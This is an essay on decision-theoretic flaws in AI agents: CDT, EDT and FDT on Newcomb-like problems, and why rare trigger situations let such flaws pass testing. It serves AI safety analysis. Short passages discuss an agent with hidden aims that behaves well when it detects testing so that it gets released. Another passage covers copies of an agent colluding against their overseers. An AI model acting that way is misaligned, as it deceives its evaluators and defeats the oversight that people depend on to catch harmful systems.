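# Decision-theoretic failures in advanced AI agents that testing does not reveal

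## What a decision procedure is and how it can be at fault

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed it mostly for human choosers, but it applies to anything that selects among actions, and AI safety researchers use it to ask how an artificial agent might go wrong. An artificial agent, in their sense, is a program that pursues goals with some independence, for instance by trading, negotiating, or writing and running code. Its decision procedure is whatever in it turns its aims and beliefs into a choice of action. A programmer may have written the procedure, or it may have formed in training without anyone specifying it. A decision-theoretic failure is a bad choice that comes from this procedure.

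Bad choices have other sources too. Take a commuter who wants her average journey home to be as short as possible. The motorway takes 30 minutes on four evenings in five and 90 minutes on the fifth, when it jams, and nobody can tell in advance which evening that will be. The back road always takes 35 minutes. If she took the motorway because she had come to care more about driving fast than about getting home, her aims would be the problem. If she took it because she had never heard of the jams, her beliefs would be. But suppose she wants the short average, knows all the figures, and chooses by comparing only the likeliest outcome of each route. She sees 30 against 35, takes the motorway every night, and averages 42 minutes. Better information would not help her, and neither would a reminder of her goal. Her rule for choosing is wrong. (It also looks good on four evenings out of five, which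 hints at why tests can miss such a fault.)

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make the same distinction in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent that believes it is playing checkers when the game is chess will play badly, but an observer can learn little from its losses about how well it makes decisions. Their example of a plainly faulty procedure is to choose whichever action comes first alphabetically.

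### Expected utility and four ways to compute it

The usual cure for the commuter's mistake is to weigh every outcome by its probability. Write U(o) for the utility of an outcome o, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action a, for an agent that has observed x, is then

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. The disagreement among decision theories is almost entirely about the hooked arrow. What should an agent hold fixed, and what should it let vary, when it supposes that it does a?

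Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the supposition as a piece of news. The agent picks the action with the highest

E[U | A = a, x],

the utility to expect on learning that it had done a. Causal decision theory (CDT) treats the supposition as an intervention, and the agent picks the action with the highest

E[U | do(A = a), x].

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It stands for setting the action directly. The action's effects change accordingly, and everything else stays the same, including whatever normally leads the agent to act that way.

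The smoking lesion problem shows how EDT and CDT differ. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. On the usual reading, an EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because refraining would not remove the lesion. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent that notices its own craving already has this evidence, so the act of smoking adds none.

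Policy selection, also known as updateless choice, changes what the agent chooses between. A policy π is a complete plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The agent finds the policy with the highest

E[U | do(policy = π)]

and then, on observing x, carries out π(x). The observation no longer enters the calculation of value and serves only to look up the right line of the plan. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that such an agent can always imitate one that reacts to each observation as it comes, while the reverse does not hold. The idea can run on a machine. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent keeps a list of candidate policies, computes the expected reward of each under a model of the world that may itself depend on the policy,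 and draws its next action from the best. Where it has several models of the world, it uses the worst case.

Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the thought that a choice is the output of a function, and that other things may compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe must agree about 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. In the same way an agent's choice must agree with that of an exact copy, or with the verdict of a predictor who has modelled the agent well. An FDT agent picks the action with the highest

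E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)],

where P is its beliefs and G a map of what depends on what, logical dependence included. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe FDT as CDT with two changes: the agent chooses a rule for deciding instead of a single act, and it counts logical consequences as well as physical ones.

FDT is the least finished of these theories. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows in general how to draw the map G. Asking what would happen if a function gave an output that it does not give means supposing a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood by ordinary mathematical reasoning. A later statement of the theory, *Cheating Death in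 Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), appeared in a leading philosophy journal.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for separating the theories is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, putting the million in B if she expected one-boxing and leaving it empty otherwise. Her forecast is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, and the agent knows all this.

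Under EDT the choice is evidence about what is in B, so the expected payoffs are:

- one-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which equals $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

With p at 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. The two are equal at p = 0.5005, and above that value an EDT agent takes one box. Neal (2026) stresses in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a predictor barely better than a coin flip is enough to make the theories recommend different choices. Even if B's prize is only ten times the sum in A, the threshold is 0.55.

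Under CDT the contents of B are already settled. Let q be the agent's probability that B is full, whatever it happens to be:

- one-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q, and p doesn't affect the comparison. So a CDT agent takes both boxes however good the predictor is, and a good predictor will have predicted this and left B empty. An FDT agent gets the same figures as EDT by a different method. It supposes that its decision function outputs "one box", adjusts the predictor's model of that function to match, and calculates an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

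Two variants separate the remaining theories. In one, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B only if she expects the agent to leave A behind after seeing that B is full. In the other, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin running identical code. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Dilemma with a twin | Smoking lesion |
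|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both | takes both | defects | smokes |
| EDT (usual reading) | takes one | takes both | cooperates | refrains |
| Policy selection, causal version | takes one | takes one | defects | smokes |
| FDT | takes one | takes one | cooperates | smokes |

Once the agent sees the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there, so EDT takes both boxes in the transparent version, though it takes only one when the contents are hidden. Causal policy selection does well in both versions because the predictor responds to the agent's policy. It fails with the twin because the agent's policy does not physically affect the twin's.

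Outside these strange cases, the theories nearly always agree. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the formulas for EDT, CDT and FDT give the same number if everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. Policy selection also agrees with them when nothing in the world responds to the agent's plan as distinct from its acts. The commuter's traffic jams do not depend on any forecast of her route, so she takes the back road under all four theories. People are in situations like hers most of the time, but AI systems may not be, because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, others can copy or inspect their code and weights.

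### When a verdict counts as a flaw

Philosophers have argued for 57 years over which of these verdicts on Newcomb's problem is rational, without settling it. Neal defends two-boxing in every version that someone could set up today, such as one where the predictor relies on a person's education and background. He makes an exception for a predictor who fully simulates the agent's thoughts. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation, so its choice may well cause the box to be full, and in that case even CDT favours taking one box.

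Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, explains the stalemate well by treating the question as an experiment. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If she varies the decision theory that the agent uses and lets the predictor respond, the one-boxers end up rich. Both results are correct, and the dispute is over which experiment measures rationality.

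Choosing the experiment is easier for someone building an agent, because she controls the procedure. For her, a decision procedure is flawed in a situation if the agent's designers, knowing which situations it may meet, would have wanted it to choose differently there. An advantage of this standard is that it doesn't require giving up CDT. A designer who reasons causally will still build an agent that one-boxes if she builds it before the predictor examines it, because its design causes the prediction, but she has no such reason to build one that refuses to smoke.

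The standard also does not favor one-boxing in advance. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, objects that authors rank decision theories without stating a measure of performance. The paper proposes a measure close to the designer's, which is the average payoff if a given theory were imposed on a whole population. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the imposed theory is CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better whenever Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001. A predictor who goes by age and schooling will make the same forecast under either theory, so Δ is zero and the designer should want two-boxing. If the predictor can run the agent's code, Δ is close to 1, so EDT does better. For artificial agents, which theory the designer should want therefore depends heavily on what the predictor has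 access to.

Schwarz objects that standards of this kind favour some theories over others. He agrees that it makes sense to ask what an engineer would build, but denies that the answer must be FDT. If somebody set out to punish FDT agents, the engineer would be wise not to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair and claim FDT's superiority only for "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour and not on how it reasons. Schwarz replies that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, since the outcome depends on a box whose contents the agent cannot affect, and that the definition of "fair" under which FDT wins is tailored to FDT. He adds that an agent facing two transparent boxes always does better by taking both, and that if he wanted an agent that cooperates, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others.

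Much of this objection is right, but most of it counts against the claim that FDT is best, and the designer's standard does not depend on that claim. If the world held many people who punished FDT agents, following FDT would be the flaw, so the standard needs no clause about fairness. The objection is right, however, that the standard favours policy selection and FDT over any theory that judges a choice from the moment of action, because it judges the choice from a point before the facts are known.

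A case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) shows a drawback of judging decision procedures from the designer's standpoint. This version comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*. An agent must take one of two boxes. If it takes the right-hand box, it will have to spend hours cleaning. The left-hand box visibly contains a live bomb, which a long-dead predictor put there only if he expected the agent to go right, and he errs once in a trillion trillion times. A designer choosing in advance may well prefer an agent that goes left, since it will almost never meet a bomb and never has to clean. But if that agent does meet a bomb, it still goes left and burns to death. Many philosophers think this refutes functional decision theory outright. The post suggests that the theory's critics and defenders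 are answering different questions, one about which choice is rational and the other about what to commit to beforehand. The designer's sense of "flaw" concerns the second question and doesn't settle the first.

What designers want can also differ from what benefits the agent. MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for keeping AI systems safe rely on agents policing one another, in the hope that each will defect on the rest. Agents that cooperate with their copies could instead collude against their overseers. In that case the designers would want the agents to defect, and a procedure that led them to cooperate would be at fault even if it got the agents better results.

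### Trained systems and the claim at issue

A trained neural network need not follow any of the four formulas. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and the result need not contain a step that computes expected utility. A network's design can still push it toward one theory. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) learn to predict the future, including their own actions, and evaluate an action by conditioning the prediction on it, which makes them a kind of EDT agent by design. In most systems the link between design and theory is looser, and a network's choices may fit CDT in one class of situations and EDT in another. Calling a trained system "a CDT agent" therefore summarises its behaviour in the cases that somebody has examined. Researchers can measure such leanings in present language models.

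In early work on AI safety, Soares and Fallenstein argued that good behaviour in test conditions does not justify high confidence in a decision procedure. They reasoned that a system more capable than its makers may face situations the makers never experienced or imagined, so the makers also need a theoretical account of why its particular procedure should choose well there. They gave the example of an evolutionary algorithm tasked with producing an oscillating circuit. Run on real hardware, it turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The example shows a search process exploiting a feature of the world that a simulation would have left out, rather than an agent with sound aims and accurate beliefs choosing badly, so the claim about decision procedures needs separate support.

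## How a flaw passes tests

An agent with a flawed decision procedure will pass every test if none of them puts it in a trigger situation, meaning one where the flaw matters. The commuter is in a trigger situation every evening, because her two roads always differ in the way that makes her rule fail, and a few months' record of her journeys would expose the flaw. A CDT agent is in one only when its payoff depends on a forecast of its choice or on what a copy of it chooses, and an ordinary set of tests may contain no such decision.

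Let q be the probability that a given decision is a trigger situation, f the probability that the agent chooses wrongly in one, and L the average loss when it does. The expected loss per decision is then

q × f × L.

Evaluators who count failures over a set of tests estimate only the product q(test) × f, where q(test) is the share of trigger situations among the tests. The loss after release depends on q(use) × f × L, where q(use) is the share of trigger situations among the decisions the agent then faces. If q(test) is zero, the evaluators will count zero failures whatever f is. An agent that fails in every trigger situation will get the same score as one that never fails, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them.

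Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to put a number on this. A clean result is evidence of safety to the extent that a dangerous system would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose one trial brings out the harm with probability d if the system is dangerous, and with probability s if its risk is acceptable. After n clean trials, the odds that the system is dangerous change by a factor of

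[(1 − d) / (1 − s)]ⁿ.

If no trial contains a trigger, d and s are both zero (other faults aside), so the factor is 1 for every n and the odds don't change. Evaluators who can build a sharp test need very few trials. With d at 0.9 and s at 0.1, a single clean trial cuts the odds to a ninth. If the question were instead whether harm occurs once in 1,000 prompts or half as often, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to cut the odds as much. The hard part of testing for a decision-theoretic flaw is therefore thinking of the trigger and bringing it about.

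### What 10,000 clean tests establish

In the favourable case, evaluators draw their tests at random from the situations that the agent will meet. If the agent's true failure rate per decision is p, the probability that it passes all of 10,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate of an agent that passes them all.

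*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains what drug safety researchers call the rule of three: if none of n patients suffers a given side effect, the upper limit on its rate is 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that before relying on a count of zero, a reviewer should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. This caution applies equally to AI.

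The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of decisions, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes for language models. At 3 failures in 10,000, a billion decisions would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion decisions would take about three billion clean tests. Demonstrating a very small failure rate by testing takes a very large number of trials, a point that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to 1993 work on software reliability.

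The bound also applies only to the product q × f. A clean record over 10,000 tests is compatible with an agent that fails in every trigger situation, provided that such situations make up fewer than about 3 decisions in 10,000. If circumstances then change so that one decision in 100 is a trigger, the bound, which was correct for the original mix of situations, no longer holds. Such an agent would fail ten million times in a billion decisions, more than thirty times the supposed maximum.

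Clean results are still useful, and Kaur argues against people who think they are worthless. For example, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold toward a system that causes a harm in 0.5% of prompts and away from one that causes it in 1%. Rare harms are harder to test for. If no one can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean record cannot shift the odds between a given rate and half that rate even twofold when the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence. Besides a large enough sample, an inference from tests to use requires that the test inputs represent real use and that the system passes because of a general property, not because it has learned to pass. A decision-theoretic flaw can make the inference fail, however large the sample, just because the test inputs don't represent real use.

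Researchers have found ways to use test results to estimate the risk of failures they have not observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability of a bad response to each query, even if none occurs, and then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities will grow with the number of queries. Its forecasts hold for up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) estimates an upper bound on the probability that the next output will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. The bound remains valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops once it is low enough.

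Both methods would help with a flaw whose triggers are rare in the tests, but not with one whose triggers are absent. The basic guarantee of Li and colleagues assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks the system will meet after release. An extension covers tests from a different distribution when the difference is known, but reweighting the results can't make up for inputs that were never tested. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that forecasts from the highest risk scores are too optimistic when real use includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks.

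### The evolved radio

Soares and Fallenstein's example of an oscillating circuit is a physical case of the same problem. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes experiments in which an evolutionary algorithm connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. The goal was a steady oscillation at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. The algorithm tried each candidate on the real board, sampled its output for about two milliseconds, and bred new candidates from the highest scorers. Because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, Layzell also had to reward strong output, even if it was noise, to get evolution started.

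Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. These were the makeshift radios, which amplified signals that were steady enough over the short sampling time to earn a good score.

Soares and Fallenstein write that a simulated run would have produced an oscillator instead. The results in the original paper fit that contrast poorly. Half the runs on real hardware did what the experimenters wanted, and when the experimenters simulated circuits of the successful kind, including the stray electrical effects they expected on the board, the simulated circuits failed to oscillate. The radios also resulted partly from the scoring formula, which rewarded amplification itself, so they are closer to a case of wrong aims than of bad choice.

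Some of the evolved circuits oscillated properly but stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in the power supply, despite extensive filtering. Here the trigger was unplugging the iron while the circuit was running. The tests lasted only a few thousandths of a second, so this would hardly ever have happened during one. That made q(test) practically zero, while f was close to 1. Repeating the same tests any number of times would have produced the same good scores.

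The experiments show that a search can produce something that passes its tests because of conditions nobody noticed and fails when those conditions change. They provide no evidence about decision procedures. They also don't support the view that such faults stay hidden until they do great damage, because the experimenters found these faults in the laboratory by examining the signal with an instrument that the scoring did not use.

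### What rising capability adds

For decision-theoretic flaws, a specific reason to expect q(use) to exceed q(test) is that several trigger situations arise because an agent is capable and widely used. For example, an agent that buys supplies for a company might at first compare listed prices and order the cheapest item. Almost none of these decisions would trigger a flaw.

A supplier has little reason to study an agent that spends $50 a week, but has good reason to forecast what an agent that spends $50 million will do. The forecast can be imperfect and still put the agent in a Newcomb-like problem, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether their own agent will cooperate with them.

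Successful agents also get copied. If the company runs 1,000 copies of its agent, they will sometimes compete with one another for the same discount, and they are likely to all make the same decision about sharing it. Copies also make the agent easier to predict, because a supplier who can rent the same model can try an offer on it beforehand and see what it does.

An agent that works for a year will make promises, and it must decide whether to keep them when doing so no longer benefits it. An agent that places single orders never faces that decision. Long tasks also contain more decisions. If one decision in 100,000 triggers a flaw, a task of 10,000 decisions has a nearly 10% chance of triggering it at least once.

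As people trust an agent more, they give it more powers. Once it may sign contracts or put money in escrow, the outcome of a negotiation can depend on which side commits first, which could not happen while a manager had to sign every order. If it may also edit its own code or train its successor, it must choose which decision procedure to use from then on. A more capable agent also considers more possibilities. While a simple agent compares a dozen suppliers and the most likely outcomes, one that generates millions of options and hypotheses will find some with a tiny probability and an enormous payoff. Simply multiplying the two can then lead it to choose badly.

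Greater capability may also reduce the expected loss. A more capable agent might notice that somebody is forecasting it, which would lower f, and it may be harder for people to predict. But its copies will still resemble it, and others trying to predict it may have equally capable agents. L also grows with the agent's responsibilities. As an illustration, if f halves, q rises a hundredfold and L rises tenfold, the expected loss per decision rises 500-fold.

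Many of these changes begin only at release. Before then, suppliers have not dealt with the agent and so do not study it, and the thousand copies do not yet exist. An evaluator whose tests accurately represent what an agent does today will therefore miss situations that the agent's success will create.

### Describing a trigger and creating one

Testers can raise q(test) above zero by describing a Newcomb-like problem to the agent and asking what it would do. This takes almost no effort, but it measures the failure rate in described situations, which may differ from f.

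A test problem's description tells the agent that there is a predictor, how accurate she is and what depends on her forecast. In real work, a supplier who has modelled the purchasing agent will not announce it, and the agent has to work out for itself why the offers have become so well judged. An agent may also answer famous puzzles from what it has read about them, while a different part of its training governs how it bargains. The test can then mislead in either direction. An agent might recite the case for one-boxing and still make concessions that any forecaster could foresee, or argue for two-boxing in a philosophical discussion and deal sensibly with its own copies. Some models can also tell a test from real work, which widens the gap between their test results and their behaviour in use.

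Evaluators can get closer to meeting Kaur's requirement that passing reflect a general property by creating the situation instead of describing it. This is easy for copies. The evaluator can run the agent twice, give the two instances a real conflict of interest inside a task, and count the outcome toward their scores. To create a predictor, she could train a forecasting model on the agent's past negotiations and let it set the other side's offers. Triggers that depend on real power are much harder to stage. A commitment isn't binding if the evaluator can cancel it after the test, and a change to the agent's code isn't lasting self-modification if she will soon undo it. If the agent knows this, it faces a different situation from the one the test was meant to create.

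### Hidden flaws and hidden aims

An agent may also pass its tests and then cause losses after release because it has aims its developers would reject and behaves well during tests so that they will release it. This possibility is much discussed in AI safety. Such an agent behaves differently when it thinks somebody is watching, so its failure rate in a given situation is lower in tests than in use. If the flaw is innocent, the failure rate in that situation is the same in both, and only how often the situation arises differs.

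If an agent is not hiding a flaw, evaluators can reveal it by creating the conditions that trigger it. The agent has no reason to resist and may even help to look for its own weak points. An agent that hides its aims may recognise the same test and pass it. Kaur observes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, more sources of evidence add little, because that strategy shapes them all.

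An agent that is hiding something can also wait for an occasion that is worth the risk of exposure, whereas an innocent flaw appears whenever its trigger comes up, even when the stakes are trivial. But better aims do not prevent an innocent flaw. The purchasing agent may be entirely loyal to its company and still lose money to every supplier who can predict what it will do.

### Can such a flaw last in a very capable agent?

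It may seem odd that a system cleverer than its makers could keep making a mistake that its makers can describe in a paragraph. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argues that it could, and sets out four conditions for a lasting hidden weakness, which the paper calls an Achilles heel:

- implantability: design or training can introduce it
- stability: it remains in the system over time
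- impairment: it causes failures in unusual situations
- subtlety: it does not significantly harm performance in typical ones

Casper hypothesizes that a highly successful agent can meet all of these conditions at once. The hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build systems with such weaknesses at or above human-level ability.

Such a flaw can plausibly be implanted, because ordinary training may be enough to do it. In reinforcement learning, a system changes in response to the rewards it receives, and many standard methods score an action by the rewards that come after it. Suppose such a learner faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and sees that both are full. Taking both earns $1,000 more than taking only the large prize, so training strengthens the habit of taking both, and a good predictor will then leave the large prize out. Casper suggests that crediting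 each choice with the rewards of the whole episode, including earlier ones, would push the learner toward policy selection instead. A learner tends toward EDT if it learns only from what its choices earned, and toward CDT if it also learns from what the alternatives would have earned.

Impairment and subtlety are compatible because the main decision theories agree in nearly all situations. But under Casper's definition of subtlety, an Achilles heel seldom or never causes failures in the situations a system would naturally meet after release, so the purchasing agent's flaw is subtle only while its triggers remain rare. If rising capability makes them common, the flaw costs money every day and somebody could notice it.

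An adversary can deliberately cause the rare situations that trigger a flaw to occur often, so q for an exploitable flaw depends partly on who knows about it. Suppose a supplier discovers that the agent accepts any offer it believes to be final. Before the discovery, one negotiation in 10,000 may have ended with such an offer. Afterwards, every negotiation with that supplier will, so an estimate of q from before the discovery no longer applies.

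Stability is the condition hardest to reconcile with great capability. Casper concedes that a system may correct some weaknesses by learning of them, for instance by reading about decision theory, or may build a successor that lacks them. He concludes that most Achilles heels are not stable by default in a system that creates subagents or successors.

How easily a flaw passes tests depends on the flaw. One of Casper's examples concerns an agent that is reluctant to assign prior probabilities. It holds one of two envelopes and knows that each contains at least $8 and that one contains twice as much as the other. It reasons that if its own envelope contains X, the other is equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, which averages 5X/4. Switching therefore seems to gain it at least $2, so it pays $1 to switch. By the same reasoning, it then pays another dollar to switch back. Its mistake is to treat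 the two possibilities as equally likely whatever X is. It's hard to believe that a very capable agent would keep paying for long, and Casper acknowledges that the agent could reach the right answer by noticing that the envelopes are symmetrical.

A CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem can know the entire literature and still take both boxes, because this is correct by its own calculation. More intelligence will make it more confident in that calculation. If it had foreseen the problem and been able to change its decision procedure beforehand, it would have done so, though Soares and Fallenstein argue that even this change would leave part of the flaw in place.

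The four conditions can therefore hold together in a very capable agent, but for fewer kinds of flaws than the hypothesis may suggest. They are plausible when the agent's reasoning endorses the losing choice as it chooses, and the agent has not yet had both the opportunity and the ability to rewrite itself. They are not very plausible for plain errors of inference like the one about the envelopes.

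### Would failures come early?

A flaw that passes testing might still show itself in minor failures before it causes a serious one. Dewey (2017) relies partly on this possibility in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. Dewey led technical AI safety research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and was assessing the theoretical programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to which Soares and Fallenstein's paper belongs. Dewey thought the best argument for that programme was that people who lack a basic understanding of reasoning and decision-making will make mistakes they cannot foresee.

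Dewey replied that if there are many such mistakes, some will probably show up as failures or difficulties in earlier systems. Researchers already thinking about how to align advanced AI would notice them and see the need for better theory. He did not claim this was certain. Some failures may appear only in agents with very general and powerful abilities, and the early failures might be too rare, come too late, or have no clear connection to the missing theory. But he thought it more likely that some informative failures would appear early than that all of them would appear only once systems had an extremely high impact.

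Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in the comments on Dewey's post, agreed with much of this. He thought a serious flaw in the design of a very capable system would most likely stop the system from working. Another likely result was misalignment that developers could easily see. He also did not expect the code to be free of bugs. He worried instead about choices that look small early in the design and are very hard to reverse later.

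He drew a comparison with the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. This works well with ordinary inputs. But a program that copies text without checking how long it is can overwrite neighbouring memory, and attackers have exploited such programs for decades. The comparison suits decision-theoretic flaws because the weakness matters most when somebody is looking for it. It is also a reason not to rely on early warnings. Programmers have had many, and the convention is still in use because so much software depends on it.

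So the two men differ less over whether failures will be visible than over how much seeing them will help. That depends partly on how many failures occur early on. If agents make N decisions while the stakes are still low, the expected number of failures is N × q × f, where q is the trigger's frequency during that period. With a billion decisions, a trigger in one decision per million and a failure in half of those, there will be about 500 failures. If people recognise the flaw in one failure out of 100, they get five warnings. With a trigger in only one decision per ten billion, the expected number of failures is 0.05, so there will most likely be none to learn from.

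Recognizing the flaw could well be the step most likely to fail. When a circuit stops oscillating, anyone with an oscilloscope can see it. But when a purchasing agent pays 3% too much because suppliers can predict its decisions, the only evidence is a record of somewhat high prices, which looks like the result of a tough market. To see the loss, somebody would have to compare the agent with one that decides differently in the same market, and few companies have a reason to do that.

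One commenter on Dewey's post argued that gradual AI progress would let developers test systems extensively, try several approaches and get warning signs, whereas a sudden jump would require them to get the fundamentals right the first time. Another objected that even with gradual progress, a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. That objection applies to agents that hide their aims, but a flaw the agent isn't hiding can show up at any time, so gradual progress should help more with decision-theoretic flaws than with deception.

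Three findings would do most to settle the dispute: how often triggers occur in low-stakes use, whether investigators can trace the resulting losses to the decision procedure, and how long it takes to replace that procedure once other systems depend on it. It is also uncertain whether a weak agent's failure rate helps predict that of its more capable successors.

Dewey's optimism is most justified for flaws that involve copies of an agent or forecasters of its behavior. Agents already deal with one another in large numbers over small sums, and an evaluator who suspects a problem can easily reproduce it. His optimism is much less justified for flaws triggered by lasting self-modification or a bet on an enormous payoff. These situations have few low-stakes versions, and an agent that has irreversibly rewritten itself, or staked everything it controls on one remote possibility, may leave its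 makers no chance to try again.

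## Losses to those who can predict the agent

Evaluators can fairly easily reproduce flaws that involve copies and forecasters, and these flaws are the easiest to quantify. A CDT agent does badly against a copy of itself and against a seller who can predict what it will buy. An EDT agent does well in both cases, but it loses to someone who can predict it and also knows a fact it wants to know.

### A dilemma against a copy

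Suppose two companies rent the same AI agent. Each instance needs data from an online service that slows down for everyone when anyone floods it with requests. An instance can keep its requests modest (cooperate) or flood the service (defect). Give the outcomes the values that Soares and Fallenstein use in their Prisoner's Dilemma: each instance gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The two run identical deterministic code and know it, and neither can influence the other. Each cares only about its own client. (If they worked for one client and both wanted the highest total, they would have no conflict.)

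A CDT agent starts with some probability p that the other instance will cooperate, and holds it fixed while comparing its options:

- cooperating: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- defecting: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by 1 whatever the probability that the copy cooperates. The copy makes the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1. A pair of EDT or FDT agents would cooperate because they would compare only the outcomes in which their choices match, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

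Cooperating can be better even when the match is imperfect. If the opponent makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, an agent that takes this into account expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. With a match rate of m, the expected payoffs are 2m and 3 − 2m, so cooperating is better when m is above 75%. Below that, EDT recommends defecting as well.

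*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) gives a general formula for this threshold, (1 + r)/2, where r is what the agent gains by defecting divided by what it gains if the other side cooperates. In Newcomb's problem r is 0.001, which gives the earlier figure of 50.05%, and here r is 1/2. Lewis argues that the two problems are the same. In Newcomb's problem, the million only has to depend on some process that could serve as a prediction, even if the predictor does not decide in advance or form a belief about the agent. The best such process is a replica of the agent facing the same choice.

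An agent can lose in this way if two customers use the same model and the instances know this, even if nobody knows anything else about the agent. Different instructions might push the match rate below 75%, but two instances with the same task and similar prompts could well be above it.

An ordinary test will probably not include this case, because evaluators usually run one instance at a time. If they do include an opponent, it is likely to follow a script. Against a script, p is independent of what the agent does, so defecting earns 1 more every time. Such a test would give the CDT agent the best possible score, and a developer who used it to choose between candidate agents would be selecting for the flaw.

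Soares and Fallenstein accept that following CDT is right for someone who can reprogram one of the two agents after the copying. Making only that agent defect would raise its payoff by 1. But a designer who writes the code before the copying determines what both agents will do, so she should want them to cooperate.

A causal theorist can also get cooperation by building agents that care about each other's results, as Schwarz proposes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. With the payoffs above, a CDT agent will cooperate if it gives the other agent's result more than half the weight of its own. But such an agent will also give up $1 of its client's money whenever that brings the other client $2, even when its own client gets nothing in return, and the companies that rented it might reasonably object to that.

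Neal defends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he also defends taking both boxes against any predictor who could exist today. He makes an exception for predictors who simulate the agent's thoughts, because the agent's own choice may then cause its box to be full. This exception doesn't seem to justify cooperation between two copies of an agent, since cooperating benefits only the other copy, whichever one the agent is.

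### Whether the predictor rewards irrationality

Causal decision theorists usually reply that the agent did nothing wrong. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis argues that people who take both boxes had no million available to them when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If a predictor rewards irrational choices, the people who make them will get rich, but that doesn't show that they chose well.

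Lewis then concludes that his opponents don't have to accept this. If a predictor announces that she will reward whichever choice EDT advises against, her announcement makes that choice good news, so EDT now recommends it and she has contradicted herself. Someone who follows EDT can therefore never expect, while choosing, that the option that is irrational by EDT's standard will be the richly rewarded one. Lewis calls the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument from wealth leaves the debate over CDT unresolved.

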